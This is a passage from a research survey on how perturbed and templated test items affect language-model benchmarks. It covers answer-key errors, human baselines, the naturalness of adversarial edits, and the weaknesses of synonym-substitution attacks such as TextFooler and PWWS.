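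4. A program draws values that satisfy the constraints, fills in the text and computes the key.

If the template's author forgets that *n* must be a multiple of *k*, the program may generate a problem about a quarter of 25 stickers, and the answer key will include a fraction of a sticker. Models may not point out the error. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) tested five models and found that they declined to answer nonsensical problems only about a third of the time. Even o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved 29% of them as if they were ordinary problems.

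A wrong formula is harder to notice. Suppose the author writes *n*/*k* + *m*, which adds the stickers that Maya gave away instead of those she kept. The two amounts are equal when she gives away half, so the formula returns the correct answer, 17, for the original problem and passes the obvious check. When she gives away a quarter of 24, the correct answer is 23, but the formula returns 11. In a benchmark with one item from each of 100 templates, this mistake can lower every competent model's score by a point in every set the program generates.

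Changing the values in a template can also give the question more than one correct answer. If a template asks which of three children has the most stickers, there are two valid answers whenever two of them tie for first place. The template writer can add a constraint that rules out ties, but has to anticipate the problem to do so.

Longer arithmetic can make a problem harder even though the key stays correct. If *n* can go up to 10,000, the program may generate a question about giving away a quarter of 8,736 stickers and buying 789 more. The steps are the same as before, but there are more digits to get wrong. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), which perturbs mathematics problems in Bangla, shows how much the choice of numbers may matter. The best models scored above 85% when the edit replaced one number with another, but most models stayed below 80% when it converted between integers, decimals and fractions.

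These details affect how to read *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), the best-known benchmark of this kind. It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of the test. *GSM-Symbolic* describes the variation in accuracy between versions as notable because only names and values had changed, but some variation would occur even if those changes had no effect. A solver with a 10% chance of error on each question, independently, would have scores on 100-question tests that vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was also on the high side of the distribution of that model's scores on the generated versions.

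*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined that result using a measure of the size of the numbers in each question, and found no statistically significant effect of the variants. The re-evaluation left out the leading proprietary models and used models from the period of the original study, so it bears on the 2024 claim more than on current systems. Authors can also control the size of the numbers in advance. *LPDS* (2026), which reuses the GSM-Symbolic templates, added more names and objects to the lists but kept the original number ranges.

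### Edits that need a new method

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) deliberately raised the difficulty. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems, and had 12 doctoral students edit each problem in two ways. The simple edit left the original solution method usable, and the hard edit made it fail. Both edits changed the answer while altering as little text as possible. An independent annotator checked each new answer key, and the researchers then reviewed every problem on which the answer from OpenAI's o1-mini differed from the key.

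In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, three are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible trios and 10 consecutive ones, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first was sitting next to the second and the second next to the third. This also requires the second presenter to be the person in the middle, which is true of a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts, and in some of the wrong ones it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

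| Accuracy (%) | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

All 18 models lost accuracy on the hard edits, as expected for harder problems. The losses are difficult to compare between models because their order can depend on the scale. GPT-4o lost more accuracy than o1-mini, 27.6 points against 15.8. But on the Rasch scale, if all the problems in a set are treated as equally hard, o1-mini's loss corresponds to the larger rise in difficulty, 1.5 against 1.1.

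Reading the solutions gives better evidence of a fault. Huang and colleagues looked at cases where a model had solved an easier version of a problem but failed the hard one. They estimated from 20 inspected errors that 40% of o1-mini's came from applying a memorised method or assumption that no longer fitted. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 25%. The samples are small, and most of the errors had ordinary causes such as miscalculation and missed cases. But the habit also appeared when they gave models the original problem with its solution. This helped nearly every model on the simple edits. On the hard edits it fixed many errors but caused many new ones, for a net gain of under five points in most models.

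Some of the problems given simple edits come from MATH's published training set and others from its test set, which provides a useful control. If the edits made problems harder, scores should fall on both sets. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 4.9 points on the training problems and gained 3.5 on the test problems, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training problems. Most of the losses across models came from the training problems, although three models also lost more than five points on the 115 test problems, where five points is about six problems.

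Automatic measures of similarity would not have separated the simple edits from the hard ones. Huang and colleagues used each edited problem to search for its original among all 279, comparing numerical representations of the texts. The original almost always ranked first, with a retrieval score of 0.995 for the simple edits and 0.986 for the hard ones, where 1 means the original always ranks first.

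### Should a capable system notice the change?

One can argue that a model shouldn't be excused for failing one version of a problem just because people find that version harder. People struggle with the changing globes because of their limited working memory, which Kotovsky and Kushmerick's simulation caps at about five things at a time, but a language model can reread the rules in its prompt at every step. A search program would solve all three versions equally fast once someone had translated the rules for it, because there are only 27 arrangements to search. And if a model can schedule deliveries by truck but not by ferry, its users have a problem whether or not people would also find the ferry version harder.

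This is a good argument when the claim is about reliability. It is weaker when researchers infer from a drop in accuracy that a model matches patterns instead of reasoning, because people would fail the same test. Those who needed half an hour for the monster puzzle were presumably reasoning. With a ten-minute limit, many of them would have failed it, even though its isomorph takes less than two minutes, and a benchmark that records only right and wrong answers would have shown a large drop in accuracy.

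People can also benefit from having solved an equivalent problem without noticing the equivalence. Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave 37 people twelve problems in each of three isomorphs. They got faster from one isomorph to the next, but only two people could accurately describe what the isomorphs had in common. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people and language models on problems about cause and effect in which changing one word changes the correct answer. Both groups made similar errors, so a model that misses such a change may be failing in a way that people also do.

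An evaluator who wants to show that a weakness is specific to models should therefore measure how much people's scores drop on the same edits, as Gardner and colleagues did for their contrast sets. Someone who has just solved the original will find the variant easier. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by giving each of their 301 participants ten number puzzles of a single type: originals, variants with the blank in a different place, or variants with symbols in place of digits.

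A human baseline would be especially useful when the edit is one that examiners use to mislead students. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave a graduate economics exam to 38 models. Adding a red herring lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6% when the models did not have to explain their answers. The drop would point to a weakness specific to language models only if students' accuracy fell much less with the same red herrings.

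Testing people on every item is expensive, but an evaluator can start with the suspicious ones. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of having a model solve varied mathematics problems and found that all three failed in the same way on some problems, such as its Problem 45. It suggests giving these problems to human solvers to find out whether the model is at fault or the problem is ambiguous.

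## Naturalness and the shift away from ordinary data

An edit can preserve the correct answer and the difficulty but still produce a sentence that nobody would write. Naturalness is how closely a perturbed item resembles something that would occur without the perturbation. It matters because models learn mostly from ordinary data. If a model fails on a strange sentence, the cause may be the strangeness rather than the weakness the evaluator set out to test.

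### Properties that come apart in text

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) check naturalness separately from the key, because changing one word can make a sentence incoherent. The table shows four edits of the review "The actors were great", whose key is "positive".

| Edited review | Key still correct? | Grammatical? | Natural? | Hard to notice beside the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
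| "The actors were awful" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The actors was great" | Yes | Not in standard English | Yes, people write this | No |
| "The histrions were great" (an obsolete word for actors) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "The аctors were great" (with a Cyrillic "а") | Yes | Yes | It looks natural, but few people would type it | Yes |

The last column is about imperceptibility, which depends on comparing the edited text with the original, whereas naturalness depends only on the edited text. Someone who sees only "The actors were awful" has no reason to suspect an edit. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) also separates visual imperceptibility, as with the Cyrillic letter, from semantic imperceptibility, where the wording visibly differs but the meaning stays the same.

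Whether a text seems natural depends on where it is supposed to come from. Morris and colleagues change Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" The new line is grammatical and means much the same, but Shakespeare never used "gonna". They note that a sentence may raise no suspicion in a kindergartner's homework but look odd in an academic paper.

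### How automatic edits make text strange

A program that looks up substitutes for one word at a time easily picks the wrong sense. TextFooler takes its candidates from the 50 words closest in meaning to the original, as measured by word vectors that don't change with the sentence. In a review about importing cables "from the us and china", it replaced "china" with "porcelain".

Synonym substitution also tends to bring in rare words. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) counts how often the old and new words occurred in the training data of a classifier for AG News, a collection of news stories on four topics. The median word that TextFooler removed occurred 736 times, and the median word it inserted occurred 18 times. The relative frequency of 67% of the removed words was highest in the story's own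 topic, compared with 25% of the inserted words, which is about what one would expect from words unrelated to the topic.

Rarity can't fully explain the failures, though. BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to suggest words that fit the gap, inserted words with a median of 344 occurrences and still changed the classifier's answer on 79% of stories. A word that fits the gap may not mean the same as the word it replaces, so the altered text can look natural even when its answer key is wrong.

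These edits can also introduce grammatical errors. Morris and colleagues ran the grammar checker LanguageTool on original and edited reviews, and it found more errors in the edited version for half of TextFooler's edits. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 texts edited by TextFooler and a similar program, cases of "a" or "an" before a plural noun, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294, and cases of "to" before the wrong form of a verb, as in "want to knew", rose from 2 to 123.

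### Measuring strangeness

A grammar checker won't object to "the us and porcelain". A language model may, because it assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text of *n* words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁))

If each word in a four-word text has a probability of 0.1, the text's perplexity is 10. An edit that lowers one of those probabilities to 0.001 raises the perplexity to about 32. In a 40-word text that also starts at 10, the same edit raises it only to about 11, so a perplexity check may miss one absurd word in a long review.

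Xu and colleagues used a related score, which adjusts the log probability of a sentence *s* for its length |*s*|:

log *P*(*s*) / ((5 + |*s*|) / 6)^0.8

They subtracted the original's score from the edited text's, so a negative result means the edit made the text less fluent. On short restaurant reviews, TextFooler's edits averaged −1.8. A cruder method, which shifts the numerical representation of a text and then looks for the nearest real words, averaged −28.9. The score broadly agreed with human ratings of three attack methods, but it was not always reliable. DeepFool, another method, generally produced incoherent text, yet against one classifier its output scored 0.5 higher than the originals while sharing almost no wording with them. Xu and colleagues had first tried a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but it accepted text they describe as word salad.

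Their human ratings also show that an edited review can read naturally without keeping its label. In a sample of 50 reviews that TextFooler had edited heavily enough to lower a classifier's accuracy to about 74%, raters called 74% natural, compared with 72% of unedited reviews. But they saw the original sentiment in only 69% of the edited reviews, down from 86% of the unedited ones. An evaluator who filtered these reviews for fluency would have kept many with the wrong label.

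Another approach is to test whether a judge can tell edited text from real text. When Morris and colleagues mixed the two, people were right 69.2% of the time on TextFooler's edits of film reviews, compared with 50% expected by chance. Readers in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* suspected 60% of altered texts. These results look worse for the attacks than Xu and colleagues' ratings, possibly because readers are more critical when asked to look for tampering than when asked whether a text reads naturally.

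A classifier can replace human judges. Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Adversarial Sentences by Analyzing Text Complexity*, trained one on features such as fluency and word choice, and it identified altered text with 82.0% accuracy. Such a classifier may detect traces that readers miss, so its accuracy indicates how far the edits have moved the text from ordinary data, which is not quite the same as how odd the text looks.

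### Making the strange text familiar

If unfamiliar text causes the failures, a classifier that has seen similar text in training should fail less. Hauser and colleagues tested this on BERT in 2021. During training, a program replaced up to 40% of the words in each text with loosely similar ones, favouring the words that mattered most to the classifier's answer. It then added the altered text to the training data with the original label.

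They also added a post-processing step for use after training. To classify a text, the program made eight copies, each with up to 40% of the words replaced at random, and summed the classifier's outputs over the copies.

| | TextFooler's success on AG News (%) | Accuracy on unedited AG News (%) | TextFooler's success on Yelp reviews (%) | Accuracy on unedited Yelp reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
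| Normal training | 85.0 | 94.6 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Training on substitutions | 52.4 | 94.8 | 29.8 | 97.1 |
| Training on substitutions and post-processing | 3.9 | 93.8 | 4.4 | 96.6 |
| Post-processing only | 10.3 | 87.9 | 6.1 | 94.5 |

Hauser and colleagues conclude that the attacks succeed mainly by feeding the model poor data. The clearest evidence is the accuracy on unedited news stories, because it involves no search for damaging words. On these stories, random substitutions in the post-processing step lowered the normally trained classifier's accuracy by 6.7 points but the retrained classifier's by only one point. Strange wording alone was therefore enough to cause errors, and retraining on it removed most of them.

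The fall from 52% to 4% is evidence that the attacks that still worked after retraining depended on the particular combination of words the search had found, and that random replacement broke this combination. The randomly altered copies were strange too, often with a larger share of words replaced than in TextFooler's own edits, yet the retrained classifier usually classified them correctly. The 4% is not a fair measure of security, because TextFooler searched for edits against the classifier without the post-processing step. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect an attack on the whole system would still be difficult.

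Retraining may have helped for another reason. When Hauser and colleagues had people rate the attacks' substitutions, most did not preserve the meaning. Training on such substitutions with the original labels may have taught the classifier to ignore changes it should have noticed, which is the fault that Tramèr and colleagues found in image classifiers. Familiarity with an attack's edits did not always help, however. On Yelp, a classifier trained on 179,335 of TextFooler's own successful edits was no harder to attack than before. Hauser and colleagues suspect that these edits were too slight to be useful training data, since 26% of them changed only one or two words.

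The word counts come from the data for one task. BERT had already seen far more text than that, and current language models have seen more still, so these models may have seen a word many times even if it occurs only 18 times in AG News. The experiment explains failures of that generation of classifiers, but someone would have to repeat it on a current model before attributing that model's errors to rare words.

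### Which substitutions readers find odd

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) had people score how suspicious film-review sentences looked from 1 to 5, which gives more detail than a yes-or-no judgement of whether a text has been altered. They trained models to predict the scores and used the predictions to generate less suspicious edits. The raters often disagreed, and their scores were on average 0.61 points from the median for the same sentence.

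The sentences with the worst scores shared some features. *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), a workshop paper by the same researchers, examines three of them: changed names of people, places and organisations, inflections that didn't fit the sentence, and foreign words, such as the French "lois" ("laws") in place of "bill". Raters saw 1,800 customer reviews beside TextFooler's versions, with the changed words in colour, and scored each pair from 1 for "very close" to 5 for "very different".

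The average score was 2.82. It was 3.12 for the 100 reviews with a changed name, 2.84 for the 598 with a wrong inflection and 2.78 for the 22 with a foreign word. Only changed names had a statistically significant effect, and the three features together explained about 0.4% of the variation in scores. Most of the variation must come from other features of the reviews or from differences between the raters. The scores also reflect changes in meaning as well as oddness, because a reader who can see the original will mark "porcelain" down for no longer referring to a country.

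The researchers then had TextFooler re-edit the 449 reviews that scored 4 or 5, under rules against all three kinds of change. Scores improved for 247 of them, and the average over all the reviews improved to 2.54. These figures probably overstate the benefit. Most of the reviews had been scored by a single person, so some of the worst scores would have improved on a second rating even without a new edit. The new average also used the second version of a review only where it scored better, so the average could not have got worse.

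### Whether unnatural items count

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska think robustness research has concentrated too much on trivial, "machine-centric" manipulation of symbols. Replacing words one at a time turns "the movie was good" into "the film was nice" but never into "an enjoyable thriller", the kind of variation a film-review classifier will meet. They would rather test linguistic phenomena such as negation, as Otmakhova and colleagues later did in FLUKE. Hauser and colleagues write that high success rates are easier to publish, but that an attack that succeeds 10–20% of the time with valid examples would teach researchers more than one that succeeds 80–90% of the time with nonsensical words.

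Strange inputs do occur, however, such as messages that people mangle to get past an abuse filter. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that researchers have mixed up several uses of altered text, including security, evaluation and data augmentation. For security, they want tests to start from real attackers' goals, and they simulate attackers with simple rules. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska themselves point out that rare words and constructions are collectively common, so a model that handles only typical sentences will not handle ordinary text either.

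If people agree that a clumsy review is positive, "negative" is a wrong answer however clumsy the review is. But a correct key does not always make naturalness irrelevant, because the item must also contain enough evidence for the answer. The classifier in the workshop paper predicted the gender of each review's author, which no edit can change. The key would still be correct if a program replaced the whole review with unrelated text, but a wrong answer would then not reveal a fault in the model. Evaluators can check whether an item contains enough evidence by having people try it, at least for tasks that people can do.

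Test items should be natural, and in roughly the proportions found in real data, if the score is supposed to predict performance in ordinary use. A simulated attack also needs natural text if it must convince a reader as well as get past a model, as with a fake review or a phishing email. In other attacks, the readers are on the attacker's side. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally distributed PDF, whose readers know that someone has altered it and don't mind as long as they can still read the content.

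Training data can be less natural. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, accepts misspelled and ungrammatical edits only when the purpose is to make a model more robust. Even then, the edits may not help. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 of TextFooler's edits to BERT's training data, BERT became slightly less accurate on ordinary reviews and no harder to attack.

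A test of what a model relies on can also use unnatural items, but it needs a control. Suppose a classifier fails on 30% of reviews after a program replaces the adjectives with rare synonyms. If it fails on 28% when the program instead replaces words that don't affect the sentiment with equally rare synonyms, the test shows very little about whether the classifier relies on adjectives.

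## Replacing words with synonyms

Many of the oddest edits in the previous section came from programs that try to insert synonyms. Most common words have several meanings, and a synonym usually shares only one of them. A good substitute has to match the original word's meaning in that sentence and fit the words around it.

A word's synonyms depend on the sense in which it is used. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) illustrates this with the film review "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and its synonym is "commend". The word can also mean to push for something, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, and its synonyms are then "urge" and "advocate". "I highly urge it" is not a sensible comment on a film. Even "I highly commend it" sounds stiffer than the original, so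 a correct synonym can still make an item less natural.

### Where the substitutes come from

The oldest source of synonyms is a dictionary. Most programs use WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. If the intended sense is known, a program can look up the right set. PWWS, an attack from 2019, instead pools the synonyms of every sense, so "urge" and "commend" are equally good candidates to replace "recommend".

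Another source of synonyms is a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that often appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so a program can treat a word's nearest neighbours as its synonyms. But opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also appear in similar contexts. TextFooler therefore uses an embedding whose developers "counter-fitted" it, moving known synonyms closer together and known antonyms further apart. This is less effective at separating words that are merely related. In one news story, TextFooler changed "arthritis patients in Singapore" to "bursitis patients in Malaysia".

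Masked language models, such as BERT, are trained to predict missing words. A program can mask a word and take BERT's most probable predictions as candidate replacements. These usually fit the sentence, but they can change its meaning because BERT's input doesn't include the original word. For example, "good" and "terrible" both fit "The food was ___". The program can instead give BERT the unmasked sentence and take the most probable words other than the original at that position. Including the original word is intended to keep the candidates closer to its meaning.

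Chiang and Lee list 30 candidates from each of these sources for words in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". These are some of the candidates for "private":

| Source | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Neighbours in the adjusted embedding | personal, confidential, undercover, owned, deprived, soldier |
| BERT fills the blank | google, facebook, ukrainian, baltimore, chapter, this |
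| BERT reproduces the sentence | personal, independent, official, billionaire, national, public |

"Independent" is probably the closest to "private" as the headline uses it, and "public" is the opposite. "Soldier" appears because a private is also a low-ranking soldier. "Second Google Team" would read naturally in the headline but refer to a different team. TextFooler replaced "private" with "privy" and "team" with "remit".

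### TextFooler step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, a program that attacks a classifier with access only to its answer and the probability it gives to each label. One of the paper's examples is the negative film review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The probabilities below are invented to show how the procedure works.

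1. The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the whole review and 0.60 without "contrived". The importance of "contrived" is then 0.30. If deleting a word changes the classifier's answer, the program also adds the rise in the probability of the new answer.
2. It sorts the words by importance and drops function words such as "the".
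3. For the most important word, it collects up to 50 nearest neighbours from the adjusted embedding.
4. It discards neighbours with a different part of speech, and those that lower a sentence-similarity score too far.
5. It tries each remaining candidate in the review. If any of them changes the classifier's answer, the program keeps the one with the highest similarity score and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most reduces the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

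In the review, "engineered circumstances" replaced "contrived situations" and "fully" replaced "totally". The classifier changed its answer, although any reader would still see a complaint, so this counts as a valid attack.

TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing about one word in six. When Jin and colleagues had it pick the same share of words at random instead of by importance, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Choosing words by importance makes the attack stronger, but it also makes the attack more likely to change the correct label, because the words that most affect a good classifier's answer tend to be the ones that determine that label.

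Jin and colleagues report several kinds of error in their own method, TextFooler. In "One man shows the ransom money to the other", it replaced "shows" with "testify", which matches a different sense of "show". In the hypothesis of an entailment item, it changed "a kid is running" to "a girl is running". The premise mentions only a kid in a red hat, so it no longer guarantees the hypothesis, and the correct answer changes from "entailment" to "neutral". The same swap in a film review would probably not have changed the correct label.

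### How many substitutes are really synonyms

Chiang and Lee examined all 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in 4,140 AG News stories, each edited until BERT misclassified it. They used software to identify the sense of each original word, then checked whether the replacement was a WordNet synonym in that sense. They found that 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the same sense, 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense, and about 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

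One headline said that a company "Wins Grant to Study Peptides". PWWS changed this to "profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". Each replacement is a synonym for one sense of the original word, since to win can be to profit, to grant a point is to yield it, and a person's field of study is their bailiwick, but none of those senses fits a headline about a research grant.

The 75.4% figure does not measure the share of invalid items. Software that assigns senses makes mistakes, and WordNet divides some words into such fine senses that a synonym from a neighbouring sense may do no harm. An appendix to the paper splits the same 26,600 words somewhat differently, with 16.2% matching the sense and 73.2% not matching. More importantly, the task is to identify a story's topic, and a bad substitution can leave the topic unchanged. "Around the cosmos" is an odd replacement for "Around the world", but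 the story is still about a Ukrainian presidential candidate.

However, the stories averaged more than six replaced words each. If each replacement independently had a 90% chance of being right, only 53% of stories with six replacements would have no errors. A substitution method therefore needs a very low error rate per word to keep most texts with many replacements free of mistakes.

For the other sources, Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News and sorted 30 candidates for each. The table gives the average number of each type:

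| Type of candidate | Adjusted embedding | BERT fills the blank | BERT reproduces the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Even with the adjusted embedding, a program would have to check 30 candidates for each of four or five words to find one synonym in the right sense. The adjustment did keep out the antonyms. Chiang and Lee did not have people judge the words in the last row, but their examples suggest that most are unusable. Some may be usable, because WordNet doesn't list every phrase or loose equivalent a writer might choose.

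The later steps don't seem to make up for the low share of synonyms among the candidates. When TextFooler attacked BERT on AG News, 0.8% of the words it inserted were synonyms in the right sense, compared with 0.7% of the 30 nearest neighbours.

### Why searching for failures makes it worse

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.5 million edited texts from twelve attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers. In one example, the classifier correctly labeled a review containing "the acting is amateurish" as negative. An attack called IGA replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", and the classifier switched to positive. The attack counts as a success even though both labels were correct.

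Invalid edits are common among successful attacks because the program keeps only edits that change the classifier's answer. An edit that reverses the meaning of a review is very likely to change a good classifier's answer, while a harmless edit is not, so this selection raises the share of invalid edits.

Suppose a program makes 2,000 substitutions, of which 100 reverse the correct answer and 1,900 are harmless. The classifier changes its answer on 90% of the reversals, as it should, and on 5% of the harmless substitutions, where the change is an error. The "successful attacks" then consist of 90 justified changes and 95 errors, so 49% of them come from invalid substitutions, which were only 5% of the total.

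Now suppose a better classifier fails on only 1% of the harmless edits. There are still 90 justified changes but only 19 errors, so 83% of the successful attacks are invalid. A successful attack is therefore weaker evidence of an error when the classifier is better.

TCAB shows the effect of including only successful attacks. In the sample that people checked, only about half of the sentiment items kept their original label. These label changes matter less for TCAB's purpose, which is to help researchers detect attacks and identify which program produced them, because a detector also has to recognise edits that change the label.

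Stricter checks reduce the problem, but the search then produces more of the faulty replacements that the checks miss. Morris and colleagues gave TextFooler higher similarity thresholds and a grammar checker. With these changes, in Chiang and Lee's counts for BERT on AG News, the share of replacements that were another form of the same word rose from 5% to 43%, as when "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted". The share that were synonyms in the right sense rose only to 4.3%.

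### Newer methods and their errors

Blind edits avoid the selection effect, and large language models seem well suited to making them because they can use the whole sentence as context for each replacement. Kostić and colleagues took this approach, instructing Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to replace words with appropriate synonyms while preserving the meaning and any domain-specific terminology.

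In their published example, the question about Maslow, the model changed all four options anyway:

| Original option | Rewritten option |
|---|---|
| Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation |
| Goal-setting | Objective-establishing |
| Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit |
| Hierarchy of needs (correct) | Ladder of necessities |

Each substitution is reasonable on its own, and PWWS would rarely have done as well. But "Expectancy-value" is the name of a theory of motivation, and replacing each part of a name with a synonym does not produce another name for the same thing. A student who could rule out "Expectancy-value" may not know what "Anticipation-benefit" means. The rewrite may also help some students, since "ladder" is now the only option that suggests an order of importance.

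Rewording by a language model does not always lower accuracy much. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o reword the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways, one of which changed only the vocabulary. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points on average under the rewording that lowered its accuracy most, while GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. Kostić and colleagues found larger losses on MMLU for most of their models. The difference may be partly due to how the answer options were treated, since Romanou and colleagues describe rewording questions, but the two studies also used different rewriters and tested different models. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that rewording by a language model may make a question easier by standardising its language.

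Romanou and colleagues count an edit as preserving the meaning if it keeps the correct answer and all the information needed to reach it. The edit that produced "ladder of necessities" would arguably pass, since this criterion ignores difficulty.

Some recent work still uses dictionary rules. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes synonyms only from a word's most frequent sense in WordNet. The program removes rare candidates and phrases, then gives the substitute the same tense or number as the original. This works well for "largest", which becomes "biggest", and for "quickly", which becomes "rapidly". But "Who won the game?" becomes "Who prevailed the game?" The substitute is close in meaning and has the right tense, but "prevail" cannot take an object, and neither a list of senses nor a table of verb endings contains that information.

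The awkward question does less damage in their study than it would in a benchmark, because they use the edits to detect ambiguous questions. The label they need to preserve is whether a question is ambiguous, not its answer.

Bad substitutions can also make a model look unreliable when it is working correctly. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) uses edits from an augmentation library, such as typos, scanning errors and synonyms, to test a language model that grades students' answers. Synonym substitution reduced the grader's reliability the most. The paper notes that a substitution can change an answer's meaning or break its grammar. It examines two answers whose rejection counted as an error under the original key, though a teacher might have rejected them too.

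### What protects an item, and what it costs

An evaluator can leave the part of the item that contains the answer unchanged. In SQuAD, a reading test, the model being tested has to copy a phrase from a passage, so Kostić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to alter that phrase. If it had been altered, a correct answer could have failed to match the key.

Freezing the answer phrase does not protect the evidence around it. Suppose a passage says that a band recorded a song in 1956 and released it in 1960, and the question asks when the band released the song. If a program changes "released it in 1960" to "freed it in 1960", the passage still contains the answer but no longer clearly supports it. Freezing more text reduces this risk but leaves less of the item to test.

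In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can leave all the answer options unchanged and replace words only in the question. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes an IBM library of text edits, gives examples of this. This approach would have kept "Hierarchy of needs" intact. But the test then can't measure whether a model recognises the correct answer in different words, which evaluators want to know for some subjects.

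A list of protected terms is more flexible, because the program may still replace any word that is not on it. Such a list could help in tax law. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, had a language model paraphrase tax cases while preserving their meaning and numbers, and reused the original answers. Such answers can depend on exact legal terms, since a statute may define "dependent" but not "person who relies on another". But someone who knows the field has to write the list, and some words are technical in one sentence and ordinary in the next. "Interest" can be money owed to a bank or curiosity about a subject. Protecting the word everywhere prevents some harmless edits, but leaving it off the list will change the meaning of some tax questions.

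An evaluator can use a specialised tool to replace technical terms instead of leaving them unchanged. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) takes medical synonyms from BioSyn. BioSyn replaces "fever" with "pyrexia", which is correct but harder to understand without medical training. It also replaces "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it, so even a specialised tool can choose a term that is related but not equivalent.

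Replacing a few words can make a technical sentence false. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) deliberately creates false definitions by replacing terms with words that have fairly similar embeddings. In a definition of an ontology, "terms" became "relation" and "knowledge" became "aspects". TextFooler also looks for words with similar embeddings, but it relies on the original answer staying correct.

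Working out the sense of a word before looking up its synonyms, called sense disambiguation, directly addresses the "recommend" problem. Chiang and Lee advise it, and Tran's library includes it. A language model judged that 74% of the library's word-level edits kept the meaning, but that figure gives little idea of how well the synonyms work, because it pools 15 kinds of edit, including typos and missing spaces, and comes from only six texts.

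The method has problems even when the software picks the right sense. Many words have no synonym in the sense required, so a careful program leaves much of the text unchanged, and a model may look stable because so little changed. Choosing a sense can also remove an ambiguity in the original question. When Chen and colleagues replaced their simple edits with paraphrases by a language model, their detector became worse at finding ambiguous questions about images. Its score fell from 0.71 to 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They think the paraphrasing narrowed the questions to one reading. Picking the right sense also would not have fixed "Who prevailed the game?" or the names of Maslow's rivals.

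Kostić and colleagues also had their rewriting model list every word it changed and its substitute. A reviewer who saw that list next to the question could spot "Ladder of necessities" in seconds. At 20 seconds per item, reading all 15,858 questions in their version of MMLU would take about 88 hours. A random sample of 500 would take less than three hours and give a fair idea of how often the model renamed something it was supposed to leave alone.

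## Paraphrase models, back-translation and rewriting by language models

Paraphrase programs rewrite a whole sentence instead of replacing one word at a time. They seldom produce anything as clumsy as "Who prevailed the game?", but their mistakes are harder to spot because there is no short list of substitutions to check. For example, a program might turn "Who won the game?" into "Which team came out on top?" The new question is fluent, but it assumes that the winner was a team, which is wrong if the game was chess.

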